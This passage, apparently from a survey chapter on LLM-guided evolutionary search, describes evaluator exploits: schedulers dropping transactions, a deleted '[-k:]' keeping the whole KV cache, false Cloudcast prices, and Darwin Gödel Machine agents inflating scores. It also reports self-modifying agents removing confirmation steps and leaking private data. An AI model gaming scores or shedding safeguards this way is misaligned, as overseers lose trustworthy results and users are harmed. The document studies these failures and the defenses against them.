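| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 | 1.32 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | about 200 | 4,973 | about 1.28 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 | 0.07 |

The last column divides the number of transactions by the makespan. This rate is the real goal, and ranking by it reverses the order that makespan gives. Makespan can stand in for the rate only if every schedule contains the same transactions, and the evaluator never checked that. Scoring the rate directly would have removed the reward for dropping almost every transaction, but a program could still have gained by leaving out the transactions that delay others most. The evaluator would therefore have needed the check with either score.

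Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with the one-transaction program. A study with a single run would have had a 5% chance of including one of these exploits, and a study with three runs about 15%. The exploits also made AdaEvolve's average misleading. Across all 40 runs it was 4,766, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. If both exploits scored 21,277, the other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

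Oved and colleagues kept these programs in their results so that readers could compare them with earlier work. In a companion paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) reran the winners and counted the transactions. Three of the 120 winners had left some out. The audit reduced AdaEvolve's best score from 5.06 to 1.02 times the best score from independent sampling with the same number of tokens, because nearly all of its apparent advantage had come from programs that did almost no scheduling. OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02, and EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winners scheduled every transaction.

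### Exploits in other searches

Researchers met such exploits long before they used language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects many of them. In one case, GenProg, which repairs software by evolution, had to fix a program for sorting lists. The test had almost the same gap as the scheduling evaluator. It checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg arrived at a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted.

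Poudel and colleagues found another in their KV-cache searches. Two policies that were supposed to discard 88% of the cache scored 95.6, and the score with the whole cache intact was 95.7. When the researchers looked at which tokens the policies kept, they found that both kept all of them. The model had deleted five characters from the last line of a function:

```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]    # before
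return np.argpartition(scores, -k)         # after
```

The first part of the line rearranges the token positions so that the k highest-scoring ones come last, and the deleted `[-k:]` keeps only those k. Without it, the function returns every position, and the evaluator didn't check how many it received. After the researchers restored `[-k:]`, one policy scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. The policy from their separate main search scored 84.6 under the same conditions. The exploit had hidden the difference between the first two policies. When a policy keeps every token, how it ranks them no longer affects its score, so selection can't favor the better ranking method.

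A later search lost a good policy in the same way. By iteration 1,073 it had a genuine policy that scored 90.7. At iteration 1,264, a program with the same deletion scored 95.6 and became the best. The search didn't keep the genuine policy.

Cheng and colleagues report several exploits from their ten problems. One problem was to balance the parts of a language model (called experts) across many processors, and one program achieved a good balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. In Prism, a task about placing language models on processors, one program deleted the variable that held the memory limit. Reading the limit then caused an error, which the program caught and ignored, so it could place models as if memory were unlimited.

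Their Cloudcast task is to send data to several cloud regions at the lowest transfer cost. One program cut the cost 90% by not sending some of the data. Oved and colleagues later found a subtler exploit in the same task. The simulator calculates a plan's cost from prices the program submits, not those in the original network, so a program can deliver all the data and still report a fraction of the true cost. It isn't clear from any of these cases whether the model tried to exploit the evaluator. Dropping `[-k:]` could easily be a mistake, and selection would still favor it.

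*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study of 11 mathematicians who set up more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve in three months, describes exploits as a frequent failure. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve produced a new kind of list with its own definition of length. If an evaluator uses that length to count items, the program can set the count to any number. Another user said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The mathematicians typically started with short experiments, looked for loopholes in the results, closed them and started again before committing to a search of several days.

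### How selection spreads an exploit

Even a very rare exploit can determine the result of a search, because the search returns its highest-scoring candidate rather than an average one. If one proposal in 10,000 contains an exploit, a search with 100 proposals has about a 1% chance of producing one. With 8,000 proposals, the number each system made on each of Oved and colleagues' tasks, the chance is 55%.

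Once an exploit appears, the loop multiplies it. Suppose a population of 40 contains one program with a score of 21,277 and 39 genuine ones with scores of 4,300. If the search picks parents in proportion to their scores, each exploit is almost five times as likely to become a parent as each genuine program. If every child inherits the exploit from its parent and the children replace the whole population, the expected shares are roughly:

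| Generation | Share of the population with the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 4 | 94% |

Most edits change some other part of the program and leave the exploit in place. A child that loses it drops back to a score of about 4,300 and has little chance of becoming a parent. Including high-scoring programs in the prompt as examples, as some systems do, adds to the effect because the exploit can then appear in the prompt even when the parent doesn't contain it. Migration between islands can carry it to the rest of the population.

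Real systems choose parents in more complicated ways, but the result can be much the same. In the scheduling run that the exploit affected most, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. Those candidates contributed nothing to the search for a better scheduler.

### Defenses and their gaps

No single defense covers all three failures.

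| Defense | Fitting the test cases | Luck | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases | Reveal it if they resemble real use | Reveal it | Usually miss them |
| Complete validity check | Misses it | Misses it | Stops those its author foresaw |
| Limited edits | May reduce it | Miss it | Make some harder to write |
| Protected parameters | Miss it | Miss it | Stop tampering but not false output |
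| Critique of the evaluator beforehand | May notice narrow tests | May notice noisy tests | Catches familiar patterns |
| Second agent that inspects candidates | May notice hard-coded answers | Misses it | Catches those it recognizes in the code |
| Re-execution of winners | Misses it on the same cases | Reveals it with new random draws | Catches them only with a stricter check |

Held-out cases are test cases that the search never uses. Researchers have to collect them or set aside cases that the search could have used, and they lose their value once they influence selection. Poudel and colleagues evaluated each policy on a small sample of RULER tasks and then on a second sample that they call held-out, but the second score made up 75% of the fitness. The search therefore selected on both samples, and neither could show whether a policy had overfitted to them. The tests with another model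 and longer prompts provided better evidence about overfitting.

Testing on new cases rarely exposes an exploit, because the evaluator still has the same gap. The program that kept the entire KV cache scored 96.1 on the first sample and 95.6 on the second. Likewise, a scheduler that drops 99 transactions from one workload can do the same to the next.

A complete validity check rejects such programs. For the scheduler, the evaluator would only need to confirm that each of the 100 transactions appears exactly once. In load balancing, Cheng and colleagues added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy. Poudel and colleagues now treat a policy as invalid, whatever its score, unless it returns exactly the permitted number of token positions, with no duplicates and none outside the prompt.

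The best evidence for thorough checks comes from comparing tasks. Oved and colleagues audited the winners of 120 runs on each of two geometry problems whose evaluators check the output properly. One is to pack circles into a square. The other, the Heilbronn problem, is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. None of the 240 winners was an exploit. In Prism, by contrast, the best program in 22 of 120 runs answered only 2% of requests. The logs recorded the success rate, so the researchers could exclude these programs without rerunning them.

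Such a check usually takes very little computing time, but it tests only the requirements its author thought of. The Cloudcast plans with false prices delivered all the data, so they passed the check on delivery. A rule that is too strict can also reject good candidates. The best KV-cache policy keeps tokens in blocks of 20, so the number it keeps doesn't always match the permitted number exactly, and Poudel and colleagues needed a looser rule for policies of this kind.

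### Limiting what a candidate can change

Another approach is to limit which parts of the program the model can edit. Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent and harder to notice when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could edit only selected parts. The deleted memory limit and the missing Cloudcast data both came from full rewrites. With limited edits, the memory limit could have stayed outside the part the model was allowed to change. Cheng and colleagues cite these cases as evidence but report no rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

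Small edits may also reduce overfitting to the test cases. On a task with noisy network measurements, OpenEvolve, using small edits, produced programs of 174 lines, compared with 868 for GEPA, and the shorter programs worked better on other data. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the edits may not be the reason. But small edits make it harder to reach a very different design. Cheng and colleagues suggest first removing any code that doesn't need to evolve, then starting with edits and allowing full rewrites only if the search needs more variety.

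The KV-cache exploit shows how little this defense can do when the important line is inside the editable part. Five missing characters were enough.

A parameter is protected only if candidates can't change it. Comments that mark the editable block don't ensure this on their own. In the long KV-cache search, the deletion was in a function outside the block. OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention the markers, and the code that applied edits accepted changes anywhere in the file. Poudel and colleagues propose rejecting any edit outside the block and telling the model about this rule. The check would take about ten lines of code.

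A candidate's output can produce a false score even when the evaluator is fully protected from modification. AlphaEvolve can't modify its evaluation function, but the list with a false length didn't require that. To prevent such errors, the evaluator has to calculate every important quantity itself. For Cloudcast, that means taking prices from the original network. For the list, the evaluator could copy the items into an ordinary list and count those. These changes take some programming work and slow each test slightly, but they don't restrict the search for new designs.

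### Inspection by language models

The interface for AlphaEvolve includes a critique agent, a language model that reviews the problem description, the starting program and the evaluator before the search begins. Its prompt lists patterns that have led to exploits. Users can also run the evaluator on a first program and check the result. Both steps use very little compute compared with a search that makes thousands of model calls over several days. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, whose authors developed the interface, describes the critique as effective against common exploits but gives no detection rate. Exploits still appeared regularly during searches. The critique agent can't examine programs that the search hasn't generated yet, and the more inventive exploits are hard to predict from the evaluator alone.

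Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, check candidates for exploits during the search. Their system, Vesper, uses a coding agent to write each candidate and an evaluator to score it. A second agent then reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper bars flagged candidates from becoming parents, so an exploit that the agent recognizes can't spread to later candidates.

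They tested this on packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, where the score is the sum of the radii. Every run had a budget of 40 million tokens. Either GPT-5.2-Codex or the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-mini generated the candidates, and the cheaper model always did the inspecting. In some runs, the agents could also look up earlier attempts in a database. The table gives averages over two runs, except for the best valid score, which is the higher of the two.

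| Model writing candidates | Database | Inspection | Candidates | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | No | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
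| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | No | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |

Exploits were a problem with the stronger model. Its highest raw score without inspection was over 10 billion, although the radii of 26 non-overlapping circles in the square can't add up to more than 2.88. With inspection, no impossible scores remained.

However, inspection didn't improve the best valid result in any of the four comparisons. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it helped the stronger model, but their figures show a tie without the database and a lower score with it. Inspection also used tokens that could have gone into new candidates, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer. They also attribute the weaker model's lower scores to this overhead. That explanation is doubtful because the weaker model produced only 3% to 8% fewer candidates. With two runs per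 condition, the differences could easily be due to chance.

To get valid results for the runs without inspection, the researchers discarded every score above 3. The remaining results were at least as good as those from the runs with inspection. This works here because geometry limits the score, but most tasks have no such limit. A second agent is likely to be more useful where nobody knows which scores are impossible. It could also notice an exploit whose score looks plausible, such as OpenEvolve's schedule with 45 missing transactions. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how often the agent flagged a genuine solution or missed an exploit, so its reliability remains uncertain.

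They conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The contrast between their two models is large, and the weaker one had no impossible scores even without inspection, but the comparison covers only those two models on one task. The exploits in the KV-cache searches came from a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, which is small enough to run on a single machine. When Oved and colleagues repeated their scheduling experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, they found no exploits among 118 winners. How often exploits occur seems to depend on the evaluator and the task as well as the model.

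### Re-execution of winners

Checking every candidate thoroughly can take a lot of computation, but only candidates that would become the new best need a thorough check. Oved and colleagues went through each scheduling run in order and re-executed a program only if its score beat the best score that had passed the check so far. This took about six executions per run instead of 200. They applied the same check to the programs from independent sampling, because checking only one side would have biased the comparison.

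Retesting finalists reduces the effect of noise, but the best of the new scores still tends to be too high. With ten equally good finalists, it is too high by an average of 1.54 times the standard error of the retest. Scoring the winner of the retest once more, and reporting that score, gives an unbiased result.

An audit after the search can correct the reported score, but it can't recover the proposals wasted on the exploit. In three scheduling runs, exploits filled the entire upper part of the archive, so Oved and colleagues had to drop those runs. Re-execution also requires that the programs still work, and in Cloudcast, seven of the 120 winners wouldn't run again.

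Counting deliveries showed that two of the other 113 programs had sent no data at all. Two more had submitted false prices. Running them again produced the same false cost, so Oved and colleagues caught them only by comparing the submitted prices with those in the original network. One of the programs with false prices was EvoX's best Cloudcast program, and removing it lowered EvoX's advantage over independent sampling from 1.08 to 1.05.

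## Safety properties that the score leaves out

A candidate can complete its task without gaming the score, pass every validity check and still cause harm that the score doesn't measure. The risk is greatest when the evolved procedure is an AI agent's own code, instructions, memory or tools. An agent's actions can affect files, accounts and people, and a change it makes to itself during one task carries over to later tasks, where it may be inappropriate.

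### How selection removes a safeguard

If fitness doesn't measure a property, selection does nothing to keep it. If the property also lowers the score, selection works against it.

Suppose two versions of an office agent differ in a single step. The careful version asks the user to confirm before it deletes a file, and the fast version deletes it at once. The benchmark has no user to answer, so the careful version runs out of time on a few tasks. With invented figures:

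| | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 76% | 80% |
| Important files lost per 100,000 tasks | 5 | 100 |
| Chance of any loss in a 100-task benchmark | 0.5% | 9.5% |

Fitness is the share of tasks completed, so the fast version tends to win. Over 100,000 tasks, it would complete 4,000 more than the careful version and lose 95 more files. The careful version is better if losing one file is worse than leaving about 42 tasks unfinished, but fitness doesn't count lost files.

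A more accurate benchmark makes this problem worse, because the careful version is less likely to win by luck. It wins about one comparison in four when each version is tested on 100 tasks, but about one in 65 when each is tested on 1,000.

Now suppose the benchmark has a simulated user who confirms instantly, so both versions complete 80%. Selection no longer removes the step, but it doesn't protect it either. If each accepted edit has a 1% chance of deleting the step and none restores it, the step has a 0.99^70, or about 49%, chance of surviving 70 edits. The real rate depends on the language model, which may tend to keep such steps or to remove them as unnecessary.

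### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known search over agents that rewrite themselves. The search is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so the search uses benchmark tests instead.

Each candidate was a coding agent, made of Python code that lets a language model read, write and run programs. The model never changed. The search began with one simple agent and ran for 80 iterations. Each iteration picked a parent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few children. The parent read the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code, producing a child. The child joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

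The best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of faults in real software, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained more precise editing tools and the ability to make several attempts at a task and choose among them. The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that the search hadn't used. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%.

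Agents kept the ability to edit code in every generation because they needed it to enter the archive. They faced no similar requirement for safety, and neither benchmark measured it. The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes and found no harmful behavior. But they reported no safety scores from before and after evolution, so a modest decline could have gone unnoticed. They warned that such a loop could amplify misalignment over generations if its benchmarks left out safety.

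In a side experiment, the goal was to correct a fault in how the language model used its tools, rather than to improve its coding. Some changes raised the measured score without fixing the fault, and one agent reached a perfect score this way. Such changes were more common when the agents could read the scoring code. A fitness score that includes a safety property can therefore be exploited in the same ways as any other score.

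### SEABench

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) pointed out that no benchmark tracked an agent's safety over a long period of self-modification. In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tested safety after a shorter period, in which an agent modifies itself during five tasks before taking five safety tests.

The agent is a personal assistant with access to 89 files of email, calendars, bank records, health data and other information about a fictional user. After each of the first five tasks, it learns whether it succeeded, writes down lessons and turns some of them into lasting changes. Depending on the sequence, it may change its instructions, its memory or its tools. It receives no feedback on safety. The researchers then switch off self-modification and run the safety tests, each of which the agent could complete without doing harm. For comparison, an agent with the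 same language model but none of the changes takes the same tests.

The 48 sequences cover four kinds of harm: privacy violations, information or rules carried into the wrong context, invented facts, and weakened safeguards. Das and colleagues attribute a failure to self-modification if the changed agent fails a test that its partner passes and a language model judge traces the failure to an earlier change with a rating of at least 4 out of 5.

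They tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

| | Changed agents | Unchanged partners |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task, final tests | 340 of 720 (47.2%) | 257 of 720 (35.7%) |
| Failed on safety, final tests | 316 of 720 (43.9%) | 0 of 720 |
| Failed on safety, all versions of the tests | 1,105 of 3,435 (32.2%) | 833 of 3,435 (24.3%) |

The zero largely results from how the researchers chose the tests. They began with tests that an unchanged agent had passed. A program then rewrote each one up to five times, looking for a version that the changed agent would fail and its partner would pass. The 43.9% therefore comes from tests designed to expose failures, and everyday use could be much safer.

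The last row gives a fairer comparison because it includes the versions that the program tried and rejected. Self-modification raised the failure rate by about a third. Both agents failed in 591 cases, only the changed agent in 514, and only the unchanged agent in 242. A change may have made the agent safer in some of those 242 cases, but many probably reflect ordinary variation between runs, as some of the 514 must. A difference within one pair is therefore weak evidence about what caused that failure, and the attribution depends heavily on the judge.

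Das and colleagues checked two of their judges, both using Kimi K2.5, against labels from GPT 5.6 Sol. The safety judge had a precision of 93.6% (the share of its positive judgments that were correct) and a recall of 96.7% (the share of actual positives it found). The task-completion judge had a precision of 100% and a recall of 96.1%. On 70 judgments that people also labeled, the safety judge missed no positives but made two false positives, for a precision of 92.0%, based on only about 25 positive judgments. Das and colleagues give no reliability figure for the attribution judge.

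In the recorded changes, useful habits became harmful. One Kimi agent wrote a rule to treat "approval needed" as a sign that standard delegation applied. It later drafted an email telling a vendor's coordinator that internal approvals were complete. The rule removed the confirmation step described in the two-agent example so that tasks would finish more smoothly. A Grok agent adopted a standing rule to include full insurance numbers in all benefits paperwork. It later sent them, along with bank details, to a friend in a note about being late for dinner. However, the test request included an instruction to send these details, so the test measured how well the agent resisted an unwise request, which is narrower than whether it would volunteer private information.

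Changes to tools caused failures most often, in 55.8% of final tests, compared with 38.8% for changes to instructions and 37.1% for changes to memory. One agent wrote a trip-planning tool that hid booking references only if the caller asked it to.

SEABench's agents improve by recording lessons and promoting some of them into their permanent files. They don't form a population in which rival versions compete to become parents, so the benchmark is better evidence about self-modification than about evolutionary search. It does support one part of the argument about selection, because the agents adapted to feedback on task completion alone and their safety declined.

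### Safety decline in a workflow search

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment closer to population search. The researchers used AFlow, which searches over workflows written as code, to improve how Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solves programming problems. AFlow scored workflows only on programming performance. After 20 iterations, the researchers tested the best workflow on requests for harmful code. The original single-step workflow had refused 36.3% of these requests, while the evolved one refused 5.6%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

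Nothing in the evolved workflow looked dangerous. It generated three answers independently and had the model choose the best, and the model tended to prefer the most detailed. If each answer has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal and the model picks a refusal only when it has no alternative, the workflow refuses

0.363³ = 0.048

or 4.8% of requests, close to the measured rate. The calculation assumes that the three answers are independent, which is unlikely for a request that the model nearly always refuses. Even so, it shows how a step that helps with programming can remove most refusals without changing the model. The result comes from a single evolved workflow, so it doesn't show how often such searches end this way.

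Stored experience can have a similar effect. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues let agents build up memories from harmless tasks only. Unsafe behavior then increased in all seven language models on all three safety benchmarks. In one test with GPT-4o, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the memories with instructions of the same length, the share was 38%, so the longer prompt was not the main cause. The memories showed the agent completing tasks and never declining one.

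### Adding a safety term

The most direct remedy is to measure safety and include it in the fitness score, as a weighted term or a hard limit. In the two-agent example, a penalty of 42 completed tasks for each lost file would give the two versions about the same average score. But the fast version loses no files in about 90% of benchmark runs, so the penalty usually has no effect. The benchmark would need tasks that make the harm likely, such as a request to delete a file whose name closely resembles that of an important file.

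Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggested adding safety to the criteria for self-modifying agents but did not test it on their coding agents. Such a criterion might make agents less useful. In Zhao and colleagues' work on stored experience, adding memories of refusing harmful requests made unsafe behavior rise much less, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. If the score rewards refusals, the tests would need to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so that an agent can't score well by refusing everything.

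Adding a safety instruction helps less. When Shao and colleagues added one to the step that chose among the three answers, harmful requests still succeeded 77.5% of the time, down from 83.1%.

### Putting the limit outside the evolved code

A limit that candidates can't edit changes what selection rewards. If the file system requires confirmation for every deletion, the version that skips its own confirmation step still has to wait. Both versions then complete about 76% of tasks, so skipping the step brings no advantage. Selection can still favor agents that get around the limit, for instance by overwriting a file instead of deleting it.

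In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents couldn't edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also suggested an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it, but they didn't build one. Other systems let agents edit more. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, where agents can edit the procedure for making changes.

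An outside check can also be a monitor, such as the one Das and colleagues built to read an agent's written reasoning before its answer goes out. On recorded Kimi K2.5 tests, it would have stopped 56 of 79 harmful answers while wrongly flagging 11 of 113 safe ones. For agents with changed tools, it caught only 54.8% of the harmful answers, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool. Checking what the tool sends would catch some of the answers the monitor missed.

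### Retesting after each change

Retesting every accepted change can catch a decline before it spreads to later versions, but ordinary tasks are a poor test for rare harm. If a harm occurs on average once in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs to run about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Repeating that test after each of 80 changes would take about 240,000 tasks. Retesting is therefore practical mainly with tests that target the harm.

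In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in searches that used parts of OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. The candidates were programs that must have permission before they act. Each search began with a correct program and looked for more efficient versions. A common shortcut was to reuse the result of an earlier permission check until the permission's local version number changed.

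This worked until the researchers introduced permissions that depended on an approval held elsewhere. Someone could now withdraw that approval without changing the local number, so some programs that had passed every earlier test began to act without permission. In 22 of 48 searches, an unsafe program still ranked first under the old scores, although every affected archive contained a correct one. All 22 used GPT-5.6 Sol rather than Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the changes. When the researchers rescored the archives under the new rules and continued the search, all 48 ended with a program that passed the full test suite. On separately written tests, three were still unsafe, compared with 25 under the old scores.

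Retesting also needs a rule for which program to run when every candidate fails. In 14 of 84 trials that started from a faulty program, the current program and both of its proposed replacements failed. In all 14, keeping the current program left it acting without permission, while returning to the original restored safety. The original was also a better starting point for repairs. For the same 42 faulty programs, six generations of editing the current version left 14 unsafe, while editing the original left one unsafe.

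In a larger experiment, full testing from the start produced correct programs that still cost on average over 43% less to run than the originals. This figure excludes the cost of the tests, so there is a net saving only for programs that run often enough. An outside guard also prevented unauthorized actions, but some evolved programs behind it failed to do work they were allowed to do.

These tasks suit retesting because the researchers could state exactly who may do what. SEABench's privacy tests are harder to write as rules, because whether an agent should mention a medical appointment depends on who is asking and why.

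## Selection and the loss of diversity

A search can fail even when its score is accurate and complete. Each round of selection replaces weaker candidates with descendants of stronger ones, so the candidates tend to become more alike. Premature convergence occurs when they become nearly identical before the search finds a good solution. Crossover then only combines near-copies, and every mutation starts from almost the same candidate.

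### How fast one candidate takes over

Many searches choose each parent by tournament selection, which draws k candidates at random and takes the one with the highest score. A larger k gives weak candidates less chance of winning, so it increases selection pressure, which is how strongly the search favors high scores.

Suppose one candidate has the best score and makes up a share p of the population. Suppose also that there is no variation, so every child is an exact copy of its parent, and that the children replace the whole population. A single draw misses the best candidate with probability 1 − p. The best candidate loses a tournament only if all k draws miss it, which has probability (1 − p)^k. Its expected share after one round is therefore

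1 − (1 − p)^k

The share of all the other candidates has fallen from 1 − p to (1 − p)^k. The next round raises this to the power k again, and so on. After g rounds, the best candidate's share is about

1 − (1 − p)^(k^g)

For a population of 40 that starts with one copy of the best candidate, p is 1/40, and the shares are:

| Round | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7% | 12% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 47% |
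| 3 | 18% | 50% | 96% |
| 4 | 33% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 56% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

These are averages. With k = 3, the best candidate has about a 5% chance of winning none of the first 40 tournaments and disappearing. Many systems therefore carry the best candidate over unchanged.

A tournament uses only the order of the scores, so a candidate that leads by 0.1% spreads as fast as one with twice the score of its rivals. When a search picks parents in proportion to their scores, a small lead hardly matters. The exploit in the earlier example spread quickly under this method because it scored almost five times as much as the genuine programs. A larger population gives little protection. With 4,000 candidates and k = 3, copies of the best one make up more than 99% of the population after nine rounds instead of five.

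In a real search, children differ from their parents, so a family of related candidates takes over rather than a single one. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (Li and Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes how this happens in searches for new input columns for a prediction model. Once a few successful programs of one kind, such as those that compute ratios, fill the examples in the prompt, the language model mostly writes more of the same kind. Other kinds, such as programs that compute averages over time, remain unexplored.

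### Why a language model adds to the sameness

Random mutation tends to make separate lines of descent diverge, but a language model can make them converge because it often makes the same kind of change to quite different parents. Suppose one edit in five switches a program to the method the model generates most often, and the rest keep the parent's method. Even without selection, the share of programs using any other method falls to 0.8^g after g rounds, or 11% after ten.

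In *LLEMA*, Abhyankar, Kabra and colleagues (2025) measured a related tendency while searching for new materials. When they simply asked a language model for materials with certain properties, 95.3% of its answers were already in the Materials Project, a public database. Including earlier results in the prompt lowered this to 58.3%, an evolutionary search with several islands lowered it to 25.3%, and adding chemical rules to the prompts lowered it further to 16.6%. Each prompt contained six rules drawn at random from a list of 14, such as replacing every element with another from the same group of the periodic table, so the rules varied between prompts. These figures measure how often the model repeated known compounds, which is only indirect evidence of how much its candidates resembled each other.

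### Measuring diversity

To detect or prevent a loss of diversity, a search needs a measure of how different two candidates are. For text, it can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to passages so that similar meanings get similar lists. For code, a common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character edits needed to turn one program into the other, often divided by the length of the longer program. For behavior, the search runs both candidates on the same inputs and compares what they do.

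The measures can disagree badly. Consider three conditions for the bin-packing rule from the first example, where `gap` is the space that would remain in a bin:

```
A:  gap >= 4
B:  gap == 0 or gap >= 4
C:  gap >= 0 and gap not in (1, 2, 3)
```

When sizes are whole numbers, B and C always make the same decisions, even though they look quite different and C is 13 characters longer. A population that contains both therefore has the same method twice. A differs from first-fit's condition, `gap >= 0`, by only one character, but it uses six bins on the six-item sequence, while first-fit uses four.

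Comparing behavior avoids both errors but requires running every candidate, and the result depends on the inputs. If no test includes an item that would leave a gap of 1 to 3, B and C also behave exactly like first-fit. In their study of 15 language models, Zhang and colleagues compared prompts by their embeddings, routes by which pairs of cities they visit consecutively, and equations and bin-packing rules by their output on a fixed set of inputs.

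### Islands and migration

Islands slow a takeover by dividing the population:

1. Split the candidates into several groups.
2. Select parents and make children separately within each group.
3. After a set number of iterations, copy the best candidates of each island to a neighboring one.
4. Continue until the budget runs out.

If 40 candidates form four islands of ten, the best candidate on an island starts as 1/10 of that island. With k = 3, its copies make up 94% of the island after three rounds, compared with 50% for the best candidate in the undivided population. Each island therefore loses its variety sooner, but four different candidates take over instead of one.

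Migration lets islands share discoveries, but too much of it undoes their separation. If two migrants arrive on an island of ten and are better than everything there, their descendants fill 99.8% of it after three more rounds. In the search for agent rules, Kumar and colleagues copied the top 20% of each island every five iterations. *RankEvolve* (Nian, Park and colleagues, 2026), which evolved programs that rank documents for a search engine, copied the top 15% every 20 iterations and never sent the same program on twice. Without migration, islands are separate short runs, and whether they are better than one long run depends on the budget.

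Adding islands makes the search within each one shallower, because each receives only part of the proposals. Abhyankar and colleagues tested this trade-off by dividing 250 iterations among one, five or ten islands. The table gives the hit rate, which is the percentage of generated materials whose predicted properties met all the requirements.

| Islands | Iterations each | Wide-bandgap semiconductors | High-k dielectrics | Acoustic substrates | Hard, stiff ceramics |
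|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 18.6% | 5.6% | 22.0% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 50 | 33.6% | 20.0% | 59.9% | 31.0% |
| 10 | 25 | 24.5% | 20.3% | 26.8% | 16.2% |

Five islands did best on three tasks and almost tied with ten on the fourth. But Abhyankar and colleagues say they relaxed the requirements for this test, and the five-island figures match their main results exactly, so that row may come from different conditions than the other rows. The comparison between one and ten islands doesn't have this problem, and ten islands had the higher hit rate on all four tasks. Hit rate measures the average proposal, so the table doesn't show which setting found the best material.

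The constitution study gives weaker evidence. Three runs with one island reached best scores of 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, and two runs with three islands reached 0.530 and 0.577. Kumar and colleagues say the lowest run became stuck with rules that made agents spend their turns on messages, and they conclude that several islands help a search escape such traps. If the number of islands made no difference, the three-island runs would rank this well or better one time in five. Even if they had ranked first and second, that would happen by chance one time in ten, so five runs are too few to show whether more islands help.

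Ordinary islands start out alike and differ only by chance, and a shared language model can lead them all to the same idea. Li and Ramakrishnan instead give each island its own kind of program, such as ratios or averages over time. When an island stops improving, the model receives programs from that island and another one and writes a combination, such as a program that divides the average sales of the past week by the sales three days ago. This method requires someone to know in advance which kinds of program are worth separating. The full system beat most competing methods on 29 datasets, but that result doesn't show how much the islands contributed.

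### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites, which sorted the Sodarace robots into a grid by height, width and mass, protects variety by making each new candidate compete only with the current occupant of its cell. If the cell is empty, the candidate stays. In the basic version, the search picks each parent at random from the occupied cells.

No candidate can take over a population divided into cells, because each candidate can occupy only one cell. However, most children then come from weaker candidates. With 100 occupied cells, the best candidate is the parent of only 1% of the children. The other 99% are useful only if some of the weaker candidates lead to better ones or if the user wants many different solutions.

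The choice of features determines which differences survive. Nian and colleagues used code length and edit distance from the rest of the population, which a computer can measure for any program. Neither feature is closely tied to how a program works. A bin-packing rule with an unused function added can land in a new cell and survive, although it makes the same decisions as the original. Two short rules that use different methods may fall into the same cell, and the search then discards one of them. As a result, a grid can have many filled cells but few distinct methods.

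A program's edit distance from the population also changes as the population changes. Unless the search keeps recalculating it, two programs in the same cell may have been measured against different populations.

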